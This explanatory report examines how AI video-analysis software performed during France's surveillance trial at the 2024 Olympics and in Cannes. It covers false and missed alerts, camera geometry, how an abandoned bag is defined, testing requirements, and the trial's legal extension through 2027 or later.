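To limit the number of alerts, RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics. For crowd-density alerts, operators often required more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, which the committee gives as the reason Cannes had no such alerts during the festival.

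To count missed events, someone has to watch the video independently of the software. The committee asked several times for this to be done on at least a sample of the video, but only some operators did it, and only occasionally. SNCF checked its incident reports and found no event that its configured cameras should have caught. A crowding problem occurred at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, but it was outside the view of the cameras set up to measure density.

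At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, the software detected two police patrols that had entered a closed area. The police confirmed to the committee that no other patrol had gone there that day. Detecting both patrols is encouraging, but at the 95% confidence level it is compatible with a recall as low as 22%.

### Height, distance, light and furniture

The committee found that results at the sites generally differed from those in the laboratory. It attributed this partly to the training data, including the size of people in the images. The same software performed very differently depending on where the cameras were, and more distant cameras produced more false alerts. The same kind of size shift affected detectors of people at sea.

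Camera height also affects where a person appears to be. Suppose a camera is at height H and a person of height h stands at a horizontal distance d from it. In the image, the top of the person's head covers a point on the floor at a distance of

d · H / (H − h).

RATP's cameras are usually at most 2.7 m high. Seen from a camera 2.6 m high, the head of a 1.7 m person standing 3 m away appears over a point on the ground 8.7 m away, which may be on the tracks although the person is on the platform. From a height of 6 m, that point is only 4.2 m away. Operators reduced the resulting false intrusion alerts by redrawing the zones. Raising a camera would also help, but it makes people smaller in the image and shows them more from above, so no single height suits every function. The committee attributes some of the police's difficulty in counting dense crowds to camera height, but it also found counting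 less reliable when cameras were so close that bodies were partly out of view.

Most of SNCF's false alerts for abandoned objects came from the background. During the Olympics, station furniture triggered 94 of the 168 false alerts, and reflections, puddles or other effects of light triggered 35. At the Gare du Nord, some of the furniture had arrived after calibration. The operators had calibrated the software in fine weather, and when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, they had to switch some cameras off temporarily. The software was much less effective at night, despite an infrared mode, and worked better in corridors than in open spaces.

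The software raised false alarms for things that resembled its targets. It reported car lights, illuminated signs and sunlit fountains as fires. In Cannes, it mistook a kerb for a person on the ground, and an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose for a gun. It also missed some police weapons held close to the body.

Not all of these errors come from a difference between training and deployment. Crowds hide people from any detector. If someone knocks a camera out of position, its zone no longer covers the right place. A weak 4G connection may also deliver too few frames per second.

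The operators also did not test these causes separately. At the Cannes Christmas market, the software detected soldiers' guns that it had missed at the festival, but by then the cameras were lower, the settings were different and the town was working more closely with the supplier. Lowering one camera without changing its settings would have shown how much height mattered.

### When is a bag abandoned?

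Some alerts were wrong only because the software's definition of the event differed from the operator's. For example, the software might report a suitcase that nobody has been beside for a minute, even though its owner is standing just outside the picture. The committee says this could count as a correct alert, since an operator can then check. The software may also miss a bag that really is abandoned if a stranger stops beside it, because it cannot distinguish the stranger from the owner.

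To tell whether a bag has been abandoned, the software would have to link it to the person who put it down. More training images of suitcases would not solve this problem. SNCF and RATP had worked on it in a European project called Prevent, which matched people by features such as clothing colour. They cancelled operational tests planned for 2024 because the French law allowed software to detect an abandoned object but not to find its owner.

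SNCF also had to decide which abandoned objects mattered. It counted 102 of its 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics as correct, but 81 of these were for cleaning equipment and only 21 were useful. The share of good alerts is therefore 38% if all the correct ones count, or 8% if only the useful ones do. A railway that wanted alerts for unattended cleaning equipment would label the same images differently, which is a case of concept shift.

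Other functions had the same problem. Maintenance workers on the tracks are allowed to be in a closed area. People may lie on the ground without having fallen, and a group walking calmly in one direction may look like a crowd movement. A developer can fix some of these cases by using a schedule of authorised workers or examining the seconds before a suspected fall, but someone must first define what counts as each event.

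The software also mistook seated or motionless people, especially homeless people, for abandoned objects. This is clearly a recognition error, and the committee describes it as more serious than confusing a bag with a bench.

### Training data and tests before use

The law required "relevant, adequate and representative" data for training, validation and testing. It also required a test phase in conditions similar to those of authorised use, with a validation report. Before the state bought the software, the national testing laboratory LNE compared five products on image sets made by the interior ministry. Performance in this test counted for 36.67% of each bidder's score, and price for 40%.

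The alert counts alone do not show whether the training data were representative. The false alerts for benches and puddles suggest gaps in the data, but even a detector trained on representative data makes errors. Checking the requirement would mean comparing the training videos with the sites by object size, camera height, lighting and background, much as in aviation guidance. The committee's chapter on performance contains no such comparison and no laboratory scores to set against the site results.

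RATP said the software had to be trained on RATP's own network to deliver its full benefit. But according to the committee, the legal framework did not allow anyone to collect additional training data during the trial. Operators could adjust zones and thresholds but could not give the supplier the images that best represented their stations.

Testing at each site would at least have shown whether the software was good enough there. The committee wanted staff to leave objects, simulate fires and enter closed areas to see whether the software detected these events. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of abandoned bags, staff would have to leave 29 bags and the software would have to find them all, because software with a recall of 90% would do so only 0.9²⁹ = 4.7% of the time. Repeating the test for each combination of day or night and crowded or empty conditions would take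 116 bags in total.

These tests should take place on different days from the calibration, with the settings unchanged. Otherwise they would partly measure how well technicians had adjusted the software to one day's weather. The operator would also need some days of ordinary video to count false alerts, and a shorter repeat test whenever a camera moves or new furniture arrives.

### How people read the results

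The committee called the operational value of the software limited but real. Alerts led to one police intervention, at Vaires-sur-Marne, and seven by SNCF. According to the committee, RATP staff forwarded 62 cases to the security control room and only a few led to an intervention, though RATP claims 62 interventions. In Cannes, officers went to check one weapon, a blunt katana that someone had won at a fair.

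These numbers are low partly because an exceptional number of police officers and staff were on site and would have noticed many events anyway. Railway and RATP staff still strongly favoured continuing. Police and Cannes officers were more divided at first, and one police officer said the software was "maybe the future, not the present".

A 2025 summary by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the system, but saw grounds for extending the trial. A report by the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, also found it too early to judge the system and supported an extension. Critics objected to more than the error rates. The national human rights commission, CNCDH (2024), described the trial as a new stage in the surveillance of public space and warned that operators tend to follow a computer's alerts.

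In a later amendment, the Green members Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown the system to be effective. This is fair, because hardly anyone measured how many events the software missed. But this gap does not show that the software is ineffective, and a longer trial will not settle the question if operators again record only the alerts.

### Legal status in late 2026

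OLN (2023), a coalition of civil liberties groups, argued that article 10 was unconstitutional. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023) upheld it on 17 May 2023, subject to reservations. One requires the prefect to end an authorisation as soon as its conditions are no longer met.

The first trial ended on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck out that provision on 24 April because it was unrelated to the original bill, according to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains in *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024) that real-time video analysis of this kind is in principle prohibited outside the trial, except for purely statistical purposes.

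Parliament returned to the extension in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and by 2026 the trial's end date had moved to 31 December 2027. A separate public order bill then proposed to widen the trial. The upper house debated this on 20 May, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026). In the lower house, a government amendment published by the Assemblée nationale sought to restore the article and extend the trial to 31 December 2030, while Green and Socialist members wanted to keep the 2027 date.

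The Sénat lists the bill as number 2026-798, the format used for enacted laws, so it has probably passed. The amendments do not show whether the extension stayed in the bill. The trial therefore appears to be authorised until at least the end of 2027, and possibly until the end of 2030.
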